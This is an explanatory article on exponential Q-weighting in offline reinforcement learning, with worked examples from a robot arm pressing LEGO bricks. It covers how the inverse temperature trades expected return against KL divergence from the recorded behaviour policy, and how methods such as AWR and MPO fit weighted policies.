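# Exponential Q-weighting in offline reinforcement learning: how the inverse temperature trades return against staying within the data

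## Learning a better policy from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning tries to learn a better way of making decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. In the offline version, all the trials are over before learning begins. This suits fields where records are plentiful and new trials are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where the record would be the treatment histories of real patients and nobody would let a partly trained program prescribe treatment.

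Exponential Q-weighting is a common way to learn a better policy from recorded data. It multiplies the probability of each recorded kind of action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the policy favors actions with higher estimated values. A very large β is risky because the value estimates come from the same data and are least reliable for the actions the data covers least.

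### States, actions and returns

In *Learning Where it Matters*, Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot arm to press one LEGO brick onto another. The *state* s is the situation at one moment, which here is roughly where the gripper is and what its camera shows. The *action* a is the next small movement. The *reward* r is 10 at the step when the brick is in place and 0 at every other step. To collect a log of data, the team had the arm move at random with probability 0.8 and otherwise head straight for the target, whose position they knew. They cut off any attempt that reached 150 steps. In two and a half hours they recorded 500 attempts, some successful and some not, with about 30,000 steps in total. Each entry in the log holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and the state that followed.

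Earlier rewards are worth more, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, which was 0.97 for the LEGO arm. The *discounted return* is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the rest of the attempt. A brick that clicks into place 20 steps from now contributes 10 × 0.97²⁰, or about 5.4, while one that takes 60 steps contributes about 1.6. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim in both online and offline reinforcement learning is a policy with a high expected return.

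The policy that produced the log is called the *behaviour policy*, written μ here. For the LEGO arm, μ is the mixture of random and straight-line movement. It is often much more complicated. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) point out in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the data may come from people, hand-designed controllers or several policies at once, which makes μ hard to estimate.

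### Action values, state values and advantages

Most of what follows rests on three quantities:

- Q(s,a), the *action value*: the expected return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on.
- V(s), the *state value*: the expected return from s under that policy. It is the average of the action values, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a).
- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the *advantage*: how much better the action is than what the policy gets from that state on average.

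Suppose the brick rests slightly off the studs and the arm can only press down or slide sideways. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the behaviour policy presses with probability 0.8 and slides with probability 0.2. Pressing has an action value of 2, because the brick usually jams, and sliding has a value of 6. Then V = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, so the advantage of pressing is −0.8 and the advantage of sliding is 3.2. The advantages always average to zero when weighted by the behaviour policy's probabilities.

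The advantage is useful because it subtracts how good the situation already was. A clumsy move with the brick almost in place can have a higher Q than the best move from far away. The true Q is unknown, so the learner has to estimate it from the log. This estimate is called the *critic*.

### Plain imitation

The simplest way to learn a policy from a log is to imitate the recorded actions. *Behaviour cloning* does this by maximum likelihood, choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable given the states where they occurred. It ignores the rewards. In the brick example, a perfect clone presses 80% of the time and slides 20%, and gets the same 2.8.

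Behaviour cloning is a serious competitor to offline reinforcement learning. According to Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, modern large-scale robot control relies mainly on behaviour cloning and related imitation methods, even though some of cloning's behaviour remains unexplained. In their simulated tasks, the cloned policy's success rate often held steady or rose while the policy overfitted its training data. Near-expert demonstrations also leave little room for improvement, and *MAC-v2* (2026) treats cloning as a strong baseline that is hard to beat with offline reinforcement learning on such data.

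Cloning has a known weakness over long tasks, which is that a small mistake takes the arm somewhere the log does not cover, where it makes more mistakes. Levine and colleagues state the result for a clone that learns from correct actions and errs at a rate ε on states like those in the log. Over H steps, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can collect new states by running its own policy, and get correct actions for those too, this drops to Hε. With a 1% error rate and 150 steps, and leaving constants aside, that is 1.5 mistakes with new data and 225 without. Since 225 is more than the number of steps, the offline guarantee is empty. (It is a worst case, and real clones often do far better.)

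The more basic limitation is that a clone is trained to match the behaviour policy, not to improve on it. Copying only the successful attempts is a poor remedy, because most of the movements in a successful LEGO attempt were also random, so the attempt's success is weak evidence that any one of them was good. Hausdörfer and colleagues considered imitation insufficient for their arm because they also needed to learn from poor and failed attempts. They instead used offline reinforcement learning, with an actor-critic method rather than exponential weighting. Q is used to distinguish good actions from bad ones within the same attempt.

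### Measuring the distance from the data

To talk about moving away from the behaviour policy we need a measure of distance. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which for a new policy π in state s is

KL(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s) / μ(a|s)].

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the behaviour policy presses with probability 0.8 and slides with probability 0.2, and the new policy does each with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458, or about 0.22. The table extends this example, and its middle column gives the expected return if the arm uses the new policy for this one step and the behaviour policy afterwards.

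| Probability of sliding | Expected return | KL(π‖μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (behaviour policy) | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 1.15 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.61 |

Early gains in return require less divergence per unit than later ones. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 1.2 to the return and 0.22 to the divergence, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.4 to the return and 0.46 to the divergence.

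KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. For the equal-probability policy, KL(π‖μ) is 0.22 and KL(μ‖π) is 0.19. For the policy that always slides, KL(μ‖π) is infinite, because that policy never takes an action that the behaviour policy sometimes takes. KL(π‖μ) is infinite when the new policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never does.

### Impossible, rare and unrecorded actions

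A movement may be missing from the log for some state because the behaviour policy could never have produced it there. For example, when the LEGO arm's gripper strayed beyond a set radius, the controller followed a safety rule and sent it back towards the centre, whatever the random choice had been. Every other movement had probability zero beyond that radius, so a log of any length would contain none of them.

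Alternatively, the behaviour policy may make the movement occasionally, but this log happens not to include it. If an action has a probability of 1% in a state that the arm visits 50 times, it has a 60% chance of being absent from the log (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). With 500 visits, that chance falls below 1%. More data of the same kind would therefore help here, but not in the case of the safety rule, and the log alone doesn't show which case applies. The KL divergence from μ distinguishes the two cases if μ is known. It is ln 100, about 4.6, for a policy that always takes the 1% action, and infinite for one that always takes an impossible action.

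When an action appears in the log only rarely, whether there is enough data to learn from depends on how random its outcomes are. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, show that if outcomes are deterministic, one record of an action is enough to establish where it leads, while random outcomes may require infinitely many records for an exact answer. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, found that rare actions caused trouble even in a grid world with 25 squares and four moves, where a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. Their behaviour policy made some moves so seldom that even large datasets held one or two examples of them, and a standard learner learned bad policies from the ones that happened to turn out well. Their remedy is to set a minimum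 count and have the new policy copy the behaviour policy's probability for any action recorded fewer times than that.

The word *support* has several definitions. Strictly, it means the actions to which the behaviour policy gives positive probability in a state, as Prudencio and colleagues define it. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, raise the threshold from zero to a small positive probability. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply a threshold to the frequencies in the dataset instead, so an unlucky log can shrink the support even though the behaviour policy is the same. For a learner with finite data, support in practice means the actions that the log contains often enough to learn from. An *out-of-distribution action* is one that is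 absent or very rare in the data for the state at hand. When actions are continuous, hardly any exact action occurs twice, so an action has to count as present if the log contains a similar one.

The KL divergence depends on the probabilities of actions, not on how many examples of them the log contains. If an action has probability 0.2 under the behaviour policy, a new policy that always chooses it has a divergence of 1.61, whether the log has one example of that action or 6,000. Kumar and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that keep the new policy's probabilities close to the old ones. They argue that if the behaviour policy is nearly uniform, staying close to it means acting at random, even when the data would be good enough to learn a strong policy. The LEGO log, with its 80% random movements, is close to this case.

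### Why mistakes stay uncorrected

Suppose the critic wrongly gives a high value to a movement that the arm has hardly ever made. Online, this error mostly corrects itself, because the arm tries the movement, gets a poor result, and the estimate comes down. Offline, the arm never tries it, so the estimate stays wrong. The same goes for a good action that the critic underrates.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents on a simulated one-legged robot, at the same time and with the same algorithm and data. The only difference was that one agent chose the actions while the other just learned from the results. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on 57 Atari games and generally found the same result. After long training, the two agents disagreed about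 the best action in more than 75% of states on average. In a further test on a few games, they fixed the policy of a well-trained agent and trained an exact copy of that agent on the data the fixed policy kept producing. The copy still got worse quickly in all but the easiest games.

This is fairly strong evidence that the problem isn't simply poor data, since the same stream of data was enough for the active learner. Sheer quantity does not seem to cure it either: Kumar and colleagues gave a standard algorithm more and more expert data on a simulated running task, and its returns stayed negative while its value estimates were enormous. What did help in the Atari games was more randomness in the active agent's choices, which put more of the second-best actions into the log. (Errors can also spread from one state's estimate to another's, which makes all this worse.)

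### The central tension

A policy can only outperform the behaviour policy by acting differently from it. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the arm had slid where it usually pressed. The answers become less reliable as the questions move further from anything in the log. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, describe two conflicting aims, to improve on the behaviour policy and to deviate from it as little as possible.

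The conflict is weaker where the data cover the competing actions well. Moving probability from pressing to sliding, for example, is fairly safe if the log has hundreds of examples of each. An action outside the data may also be good. Ni and colleagues treat such actions as uncertain rather than bad, and would keep some probability on them when the policy will go on learning after deployment. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful out-of-distribution actions were almost equally common on a dataset concentrated around near-optimal behaviour, while moderate extrapolation had more room to help on broader data. But a policy that has to work as soon as it is deployed can't rely on finding out later whether the action it chose was helpful or harmful.

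Which method works best also depends on who produced the log, as Fujimoto and colleagues found with simulated robots. When all the data came from an expert, behaviour cloning did best of the methods they compared. A standard reinforcement learner failed to learn from the same data because its critic overrated actions the expert would not have taken, and the learner soon began choosing them. They then made the demonstrator noisy, with 30% of its actions chosen at random. Cloning did poorly on this data, while their own method, which picks the highest-valued action among those that resemble the data, clearly beat the demonstrator.

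Any offline method must set how far the policy can move from the data. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) write in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that a strong constraint toward the data can leave real improvements unused, while a weak one can lead the policy to actions where the critic extrapolates poorly. In exponential Q-weighting, the inverse temperature β controls the strength of this constraint. At β = 0 the policy simply imitates the data, and at large β it almost always takes the supported action with the highest estimated value.

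## How exponentiated values define a new policy

The formula at the centre of exponential Q-weighting is

π_β(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)).

The new policy's probability for each action is the behaviour policy's probability times exp(βQ), divided by the total Z(s) so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the brick example, pressing had probability 0.8 and value 2, and sliding had probability 0.2 and value 6. With β = 0.5, pressing gets 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and sliding gets 0.2 × e³ = 4.02. Dividing by the total of 6.19 gives 35% pressing and 65% sliding.

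Plenty of other functions would also favour the better actions. The exponential is special because it gives the highest expected value available at each level of KL divergence from the data. To see why, take Q as fixed and correct, meaning the true return from taking an action once and following μ afterwards. (A learned critic makes errors, and the exponential amplifies them.)

### From a KL limit to an exponential

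A new policy changes which states the arm reaches, and the log can't show how often it would reach them. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, deal with this by scoring the new policy on the states that the old policy visited. The approximation is good only while the two policies are close, so they put a limit on the KL divergence between them. For a single state, the problem is then to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that

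maximise Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), subject to KL(π‖μ) ≤ ε and Σₐ π(a|s) = 1.

The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier that acts as its price. Write η for the price of KL divergence and λ for the price of the probabilities adding up to more than 1:

L = Σₐ πQ + η(ε − Σₐ π ln(π/μ)) + λ(1 − Σₐ π).

At the best policy, a tiny change in any one probability leaves L the same, so the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) is zero:

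Q(s,a) − η ln[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] − η − λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives ln(π/μ) = Q/η − 1 − λ/η, and exponentiating gives

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) × exp(−1 − λ/η).

The last factor is the same for every action, so it must equal 1/Z(s) for the probabilities to add up to 1. Writing β for 1/η gives the formula above.

A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that this is the maximum. For that, substitute the formula for π_β into KL(π‖π_β) and rearrange. For any policy π,

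Σₐ πQ − KL(π‖μ)/β = [ln Z − KL(π‖π_β)]/β.

Only KL(π‖π_β) on the right-hand side depends on π. It is zero when π = π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the unique best policy for that β.

The exponential form also depends on the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. With a limit on KL(μ‖π) instead, the same steps give π = ημ/(λ − Q), which isn't exponential in Q.

The quantity 1/β, which equals η, is the extra return gained per unit of KL divergence when the limit is raised slightly. For the brick, a limit of 0.22 gives equal chances of pressing and sliding, which corresponds to β = 0.35 and a gain of 2.9 per unit. A limit of 1.15 gives a 90% chance of sliding, with β = 0.90 and a gain of 1.1 per unit.

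One can therefore choose β directly, or choose the limit ε and work out β from it. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, do the latter. They find the temperature η by minimising

g(η) = ηε + η ln Z,

with ln Z averaged over states. The slope of this function is ε minus the KL divergence, so its lowest point is where the policy uses up exactly the allowed amount. Some limits are too loose to bind, though. Always sliding costs only 1.61, so with a limit of 2 no finite β would use it up.

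### Values or advantages

Many methods put the advantage A = Q − V in the exponent instead of Q. This makes no difference within a state, because subtracting V multiplies every action's weight by the same factor exp(−βV), which also appears in Z and cancels. For the brick, the weight for sliding is e^(4β) times the weight for pressing in both cases. In *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) use this to avoid training a separate network for V. They sample several candidate actions in a state, compute the weights from Q alone and normalise them.

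The choice does matter when a method leaves out Z(s), as many do when fitting a network to the weighted data. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) says that Z(s) is hard to compute from a log and describes subtracting V as an approximate substitute for dividing by Z(s). This amounts to replacing Z(s) with exp(βV(s)), which is accurate only for small β. In the brick example, Z is 1.5 times exp(βV) at β = 0.5 and 5.3 times at β = 1.

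### Three actions at four settings of β

Suppose that at another moment in the LEGO task the arm can press the brick, slide it, or lift it and retry. The behaviour policy chooses these actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 (again invented). The expected return is the average return from following π_β for one step and the behaviour policy afterwards.

| β | Press (Q = 1.0) | Slide (Q = 1.5) | Lift and retry (Q = 2.0) | Expected return | KL(π_β‖μ) |
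|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 43.9% | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.38 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 15.2% | 34.0% | 50.8% | 1.68 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 1.99 | 2.18 |

The probability of sliding first rises and then falls. Differentiating the formula shows why:

dπ_β(a|s)/dβ = π_β(a|s) × (Q(s,a) − E[Q]),

where E[Q] is the average value under π_β itself. An action gains probability as long as it is better than the current average. Sliding, with a value of 1.5, is above the average until β reaches about 1.8, when the average passes 1.5. After that it loses probability to lifting.

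### What turning β does

The same derivative shows how fast the return rises. Multiplying it by Q and adding up over the actions gives

dE[Q]/dβ = Var(Q),

where Var(Q) is the variance of the values under π_β. A variance is never negative, so with Q fixed, raising β never lowers the expected value. In the three-action example the variance is 0.11 at β = 0, 0.15 at β = 1, 0.13 at β = 3 and 0.005 at β = 10. By then the policy nearly always lifts the brick, so there is little left for a higher β to change.

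For the KL divergence, take logarithms of the formula to get ln(π_β/μ) = βQ − ln Z, and average both sides under π_β:

KL(π_β‖μ) = βE[Q] − ln Z.

At β = 1 in the table, the divergence is 1.380 − 1.312 = 0.068. Differentiating with respect to β shows that the divergence rises at a rate of β × Var(Q) and the return at a rate of Var(Q). Each extra unit of divergence therefore raises the return by 1/β, which matches the penalty per unit of divergence in the derivation.

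There is also a ceiling on how much any one action can gain. Z(s) is an average of exp(βQ), so it is at least exp(βQ_min), where Q_min is the lowest value among the supported actions. It follows that

π_β(a|s)/μ(a|s) ≤ exp(β(Q_max − Q_min)).

In the example, the values span a range of 1, so at β = 3 no probability can grow by more than a factor of e³, or about 20. The probability of lifting grows by a factor of 5. Growth comes close to the bound when a very rare action has the highest value and nearly all the remaining probability is on actions with the lowest value. At β = 10 the bound is about 22,000, which barely restricts the policy.

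When the values follow a normal distribution, everything has a simple form. Suppose that actions drawn from μ have values with mean m and variance σ². Multiplying the bell curve by exp(βq) and completing the square gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved to m + βσ². The gain in expected value is therefore βσ². Here ln Z = βm + β²σ²/2, and the identity for the KL divergence gives

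KL = β(m + βσ²) − βm − β²σ²/2 = β²σ²/2.

Eliminating β gives gain = σ√(2 × KL), so doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence. With σ = 1, gains of 1, 2 and 3 require divergences of 0.5, 2 and 4.5. At a gain of 3, only about one in 740 actions from the behaviour policy is as good as the new policy's average action.

With only a few actions, the normal-distribution formulas are approximate and work only for small β. For the example in the table, they predict a gain of 0.11 at β = 1, while the actual gain is 0.13. At β = 10 they predict a gain of 1.1, which is impossible because the best action is only 0.75 better than the average.

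Peng and colleagues call a separate KL limit in each state intractable, so they limit the average over states instead, which leads to a single β. The divergence is then largest in states where the actions' values differ most. At β = 1, the divergence is 0.005 in a state with σ = 0.1 and 0.5 in a state with σ = 1. This seems sensible, since there is little point in departing from the data when every action is about equally good.

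### From one step to a whole task

The table's returns assume that the arm goes back to the behaviour policy after one step. *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, proves that using the new policy throughout is also at least as good as the behaviour policy from every state, provided the advantages are correct. Reweighting moves probability towards actions with higher advantages, so taking one step with the new policy and then returning to the behaviour policy is at least as good as following the behaviour policy from the start. Applying the same argument at the second step, the third and so on replaces the behaviour policy entirely.

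The theorem compares the policy for each β with the behaviour policy, but it doesn't imply that a larger β gives a higher return than a smaller one. Suppose that action A brings a certain return of 1, while action B leads to a second state where the behaviour policy is equally likely to get 0 or 1.8. B then has a value of 0.9, slightly below A, even though a better policy could get 1.8 from it. If the behaviour policy picks A and B equally often, its return is 0.95, ignoring discounting. With β = 5, the new policy still chooses B 38% of the time and almost always gets 1.8 when it does, for a return of about 1.30. With a very large β, it always chooses A and gets 1. The values are correct, but they assume that the behaviour policy is followed after the first action, which is no longer true of the new policy. Methods that recompute Q as the policy improves can correct for this.

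### The two limits and the support

As β approaches 0, every factor exp(βQ) approaches 1 and the policy π_β approaches μ. For small β, π_β is approximately μ × (1 + βA), so the relative change in each action's probability is proportional to the action's advantage A.

As β grows without limit, all the probability goes to the supported action with the highest value. If several are tied, they share it in proportion to their probabilities under μ. How quickly this happens depends on the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Raising the odds of the best over the next best by a factor of 100 takes β = 9.2 if the gap is 0.5, but β = 92 if the gap is 0.05, so a value of β that is large in one state may be small in another.

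As β increases, ln Z/β also rises from the average value under μ towards the highest supported value. In the three-action example, it is 1.25 in the limit β → 0, 1.31 at β = 1, 1.46 at β = 3 and 1.77 at β = 10, and it approaches 2 as β grows further. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) trains its critic with a sampled version of this quantity, as a compromise between the average and the maximum.

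The exact formula gives zero probability to any action that μ excludes, whatever the value of β, because zero times any number is zero. When the LEGO arm's safety rule allowed only the movement towards the centre, π_β would also rule out every other movement, even if a critic gave one of them a value of a million. Wang, Novikov and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their method in the tabular case, where a policy is a list of probabilities. A neural network fitted to the same target doesn't have this guarantee.

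The formula offers much less protection against rare actions. If an action has a probability of 1% under the behavior policy and a value 1 higher than every other action's, its probability under the new policy reaches 50% at β = 4.6. A finite β also never reduces a supported action's probability to zero, however low its value.

### Why β depends on the reward scale

The exponent βQ has to be a pure number, so β is in units of 1/reward. If all the rewards are multiplied by 10, β has to be divided by 10 to give the same policy. For example, if the LEGO task gave a reward of 1 for a placed brick instead of 10, the values of pressing and sliding would be 0.2 and 0.6. The same β = 0.5 would then produce 23% sliding rather than 65%, even though only the reward scale changed. Changing the discount factor can also change the gaps between values, and therefore the effect of β.

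Abdolmaleki and colleagues write that they set a KL limit because the reward and the KL divergence are on "an arbitrary relative scale", which can make the temperature hard to choose. The KL limit doesn't depend on the units of reward, because multiplying all the rewards by 10 just multiplies the temperature η that solves their equation by 10.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues keep β fixed but divide the advantages by a running estimate of their typical size, so that β means roughly the same in different tasks. With this normalisation, β = 1 multiplies the weight of an action by e, about 2.7, if its advantage is of typical size. They tested it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and the score rose at every step:

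| β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2,710 | 5,583 | 6,832 | 7,670 | 9,492 |

The best score was at the highest setting they report, so the results don't show where a larger β would have started to lower it. We also can't compare these settings directly with those of Peng and colleagues, who used a temperature of 0.05, or β = 20, in all their experiments. (They write β for the temperature, so the two are easy to confuse.) Without knowing how large the advantages are in each case, we can't tell which setting favors high-advantage actions more strongly.

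### How the idea developed

The exponential was originally used to turn costs into positive weights, not to enforce a KL limit. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted robot arms to learn which motor commands produce a desired hand movement, without a model of the arm's physics. They built on a 1997 framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton that treats rewards like probabilities, so the rewards have to be positive. Peters and Schaal had unbounded costs instead, which they converted to weights with exp(−τ × cost). They then fit the new policy by regression on the weighted actions. After each round they reset τ, which works like β, to one over the weighted average cost, so it rose as the arm improved. In a one-dimensional example, adapting τ this way made learning four times as fast. The method handled only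 immediate rewards, so it couldn't credit an action for what happened many steps later.

The KL limit comes from Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. They were concerned that a policy chosen purely for its observed return throws information away, for instance by avoiding states where only bad actions have been tried. They therefore maximised expected return while limiting how far the joint distribution of states and actions could diverge from the data, rather than limiting only the choice of action within each state. Their exponent replaces the advantage with the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. A single optimisation gives both the state values and the temperature.

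This version, called REPS, could learn from data produced by an unknown policy, but its results depended heavily on the starting policy. In a simulated table-tennis task, where the robot chose between strokes such as forehands and smashes, a policy that started with a success rate of about 24% could stall at about 39%, while better starting policies led to rates of up to 59%. This may be because REPS reweights what the earlier policy already did, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Peters and colleagues noted that REPS and reward-weighted regression have very similar updates, and that the relation between them was "not yet fully understood".

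Abdolmaleki and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks with MPO, which limits only the change in action probabilities and takes the states from past experience as given. A learned critic supplies the values, so MPO can evaluate several actions in a state without trying them. The reference policy μ is the learner's own latest policy, so it changes with every update. The researchers also interpret the formula using Bayes' rule. If μ is the prior probability of each action and exp(βQ) is proportional to the chance of success after it, then π_β is the probability that the arm took that action, given that it succeeded.

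MPO learned stably on all 18 simulated control tasks it was tested on, with the same settings throughout. A variant that replaced the KL limit with a hand-set bonus for randomness needed tuning for each task. This supports solving for the temperature, but not conclusively, because the variant also used a different kind of policy update.

In the same year, Wang, Xiong and colleagues independently arrived at exponential advantage weights for learning from a fixed log, the setting of offline reinforcement learning. Their method is called MARWIL. Here μ is the fixed behaviour policy, and β is an inverse temperature. The method doesn't need μ's probabilities because the recorded actions are samples from μ.

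Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), introduced by Peng and colleagues, simplifies this method. It fits V to the observed returns by ordinary regression and keeps the temperature constant instead of solving for it. Peng and colleagues also extend the derivation to data from several policies, where μ is a mixture that weights each policy in proportion to how often it visits the state. AWR runs on a fixed dataset without changes.

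On a simulated two-legged walker, AWR reached a final return of 5,813, compared with 406 for reward-weighted regression. Peng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and found that reusing old data and subtracting V mattered most. V cancels in the exact formula, so the benefit of subtracting it must come from the fitting step, where AWR drops Z(s).

MARWIL and AWR both estimate the advantage from recorded returns, which isn't the same as using Q when outcomes are random. Wang, Novikov and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, the second always pays 0.9, and the data contain the first twice as often. The average of exp(β × return) for the first action is (1 + e^β)/2, with most of the weight coming from the times it pays 1. Including how often each action appears in the data, the odds of the first against the second are (1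 + e^β)/e^(0.9β). This is greater than 1 for every β, so the weighted policy is always more likely to choose the first action, even though it pays only 0.5 on average. With the true Q in the exponent, the odds are 2e^(−0.4β), and the second action becomes more likely once β passes about 1.7.

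## Fitting a policy to the weighted data, and how unrecorded actions get in

The formula for π_β gives the ideal probability of every action in a state, but a robot arm needs a policy it can run in any state it reaches. That policy is usually a neural network π_θ with adjustable parameters θ. Training it amounts to imitating the recorded actions, with a weight on each. Because the network only approximates π_β, it can take actions outside the support.

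### From the ideal policy to a weighted loss

The usual approach is to choose θ so that KL(π_β‖π_θ) is small on average over the states in the log. For one state,

KL(π_β‖π_θ) = Σₐ π_β ln π_β − Σₐ π_β ln π_θ.

The first sum doesn't depend on θ. Putting the formula for π_β into the second, with advantages in the exponent, gives

−Σₐ μ(a|s) × [exp(βA(s,a)) / Z(s)] × ln π_θ(a|s),

where Z(s) is now the average of exp(βA) under μ. A sum weighted by μ(a|s) is an average over the actions that the behaviour policy takes, and the recorded actions are samples of those. The learner can therefore estimate the sum from the log, without knowing μ and without valuing any other action. Dropping Z(s), as AWR does, leaves the loss

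L(θ) = −E[exp(βA(s,a)) ln π_θ(a|s)],

averaged over the recorded pairs of states and actions. With β = 0, every weight is 1 and this is plain behaviour cloning.

Suppose the log has 100 records of the misplaced brick, 80 presses and 20 slides. With β = 0.5, each press (A = −0.8) has a weight of 0.67 and each slide (A = 3.2) has a weight of 4.95. The weights total 54 for presses and 99 for slides, so the weighted likelihood is highest when the network gives sliding a probability of 65%, as in the exact formula.

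The other order of the divergence is harder to use:

KL(π_θ‖π_β) = Σₐ π_θ [ln π_θ − ln μ − βA] + ln Z.

This is an average over actions the network proposes, some of which may be missing from the log. The critic would have to estimate their values, and the learner would also need μ's probability for each. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) choose the weighted loss for this reason in *AWAC* (advantage-weighted actor-critic), which keeps AWR's policy loss but takes the advantages from a learned critic instead of observed returns.

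### The AWR procedure

On a fixed log, AWR works as follows:

1. For each record, add up the discounted rewards that followed, to get the return R.
2. Fit V(s) by minimising the squared error (R − V(s))² over the log.
3. Compute the advantage R − V(s) of each record and its weight, exp(β(R − V(s))), with a cap on very large weights.
4. Fit the policy by maximising the weighted sum of ln π_θ(a|s).

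The online version collects new attempts with the latest policy, adds them to the data and repeats the steps. In practice, Peng and colleagues replace the plain return with a less noisy blend of observed rewards and V's predictions. In each round, they make 200 small updates to V and 1,000 to the policy, each on 256 random records. On fixed logs of a million steps from trained policies, AWR matched or beat the policies that had produced the data.

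For continuous actions, the "regression" in the name is literal. If the policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve) of fixed width, −ln π_θ is, up to constants, the squared distance from the recorded action to the Gaussian's mean, so step 4 is weighted least squares.

The weights can also set how often each record is sampled. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robot garment-folding competition, draws video frames with probability proportional to their weights. Up to a constant factor, the expected loss is the same as if each frame's loss were multiplied by its weight, and the computer spends little time decoding frames with low weights. The same network also makes other predictions, such as the garment type and the chance of success. Those predictions should reflect the original data, so their losses need a correction that undoes the sampling.

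### What dropping Z(s) changes

In the exact loss, the weights in each state average to 1. If they aren't divided by Z(s), they average to Z(s), so that state counts Z(s) times as much as it should. *FERPO* (2026) shows that this error persists with unlimited data. The error has no effect when the policy can fit each state independently, because multiplying a state's loss by a constant doesn't change which probabilities are best there. But a neural network shares its parameters across states, so a better fit in one can mean a worse fit in another.

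As an extreme case, suppose the network can't distinguish two equally common situations, so it must slide with the same probability in both. The first is the misplaced brick, and in the second, pressing and sliding are equally good and the behaviour policy again slides 20% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal probabilities of sliding are 93% and 20%. The exact loss is lowest at their average, 57%. Without Z(s), the first situation gets 5.3 times the weight of the second, and the network slides 81% of the time.

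In this case the distortion helps, because extra sliding does no harm in the second situation. More generally, the extra weight goes to states where the advantages are widely spread. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then Z(s) = exp(β²σ²/2). At β = 3, Z(s) is 90 for σ = 1 and 1.05 for σ = 0.1. Some states with widely spread advantages do call for a careful choice of action, but in others the returns may vary mostly by luck. AWR computes its advantages from observed returns, so they don't distinguish the two cases.

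Nair and colleagues argue that omitting Z(s) is mostly harmless. The log's mix of states already differs from the mix the new policy will visit, so there is little point in preserving it exactly, and a poor estimate of Z(s) adds noise. *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes much the same argument. Nair and colleagues also used a simulated five-fingered hand to compare omitting Z(s) with estimating it from ten sampled actions per state. After further online training, the version without Z(s) succeeded on 98% of attempts at turning a pen, 95% at opening a door and 54% at moving a ball, compared with 84%, 0% and 0% for the version with the estimate.

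These big differences don't show that the correct Z(s) would hurt. The formula Nair and colleagues give averages over actions from the current policy, while the exact one averages over actions from the behaviour policy. Nair and colleagues suggest that estimation errors outweighed the benefit of the correction. *FERPO* instead normalises the weights within each state, which requires several actions from the same state, and a log of continuous states seldom has them. Another common step, dividing all the weights in a batch by their total, doesn't restore the balance between states because it scales every weight by the same amount.

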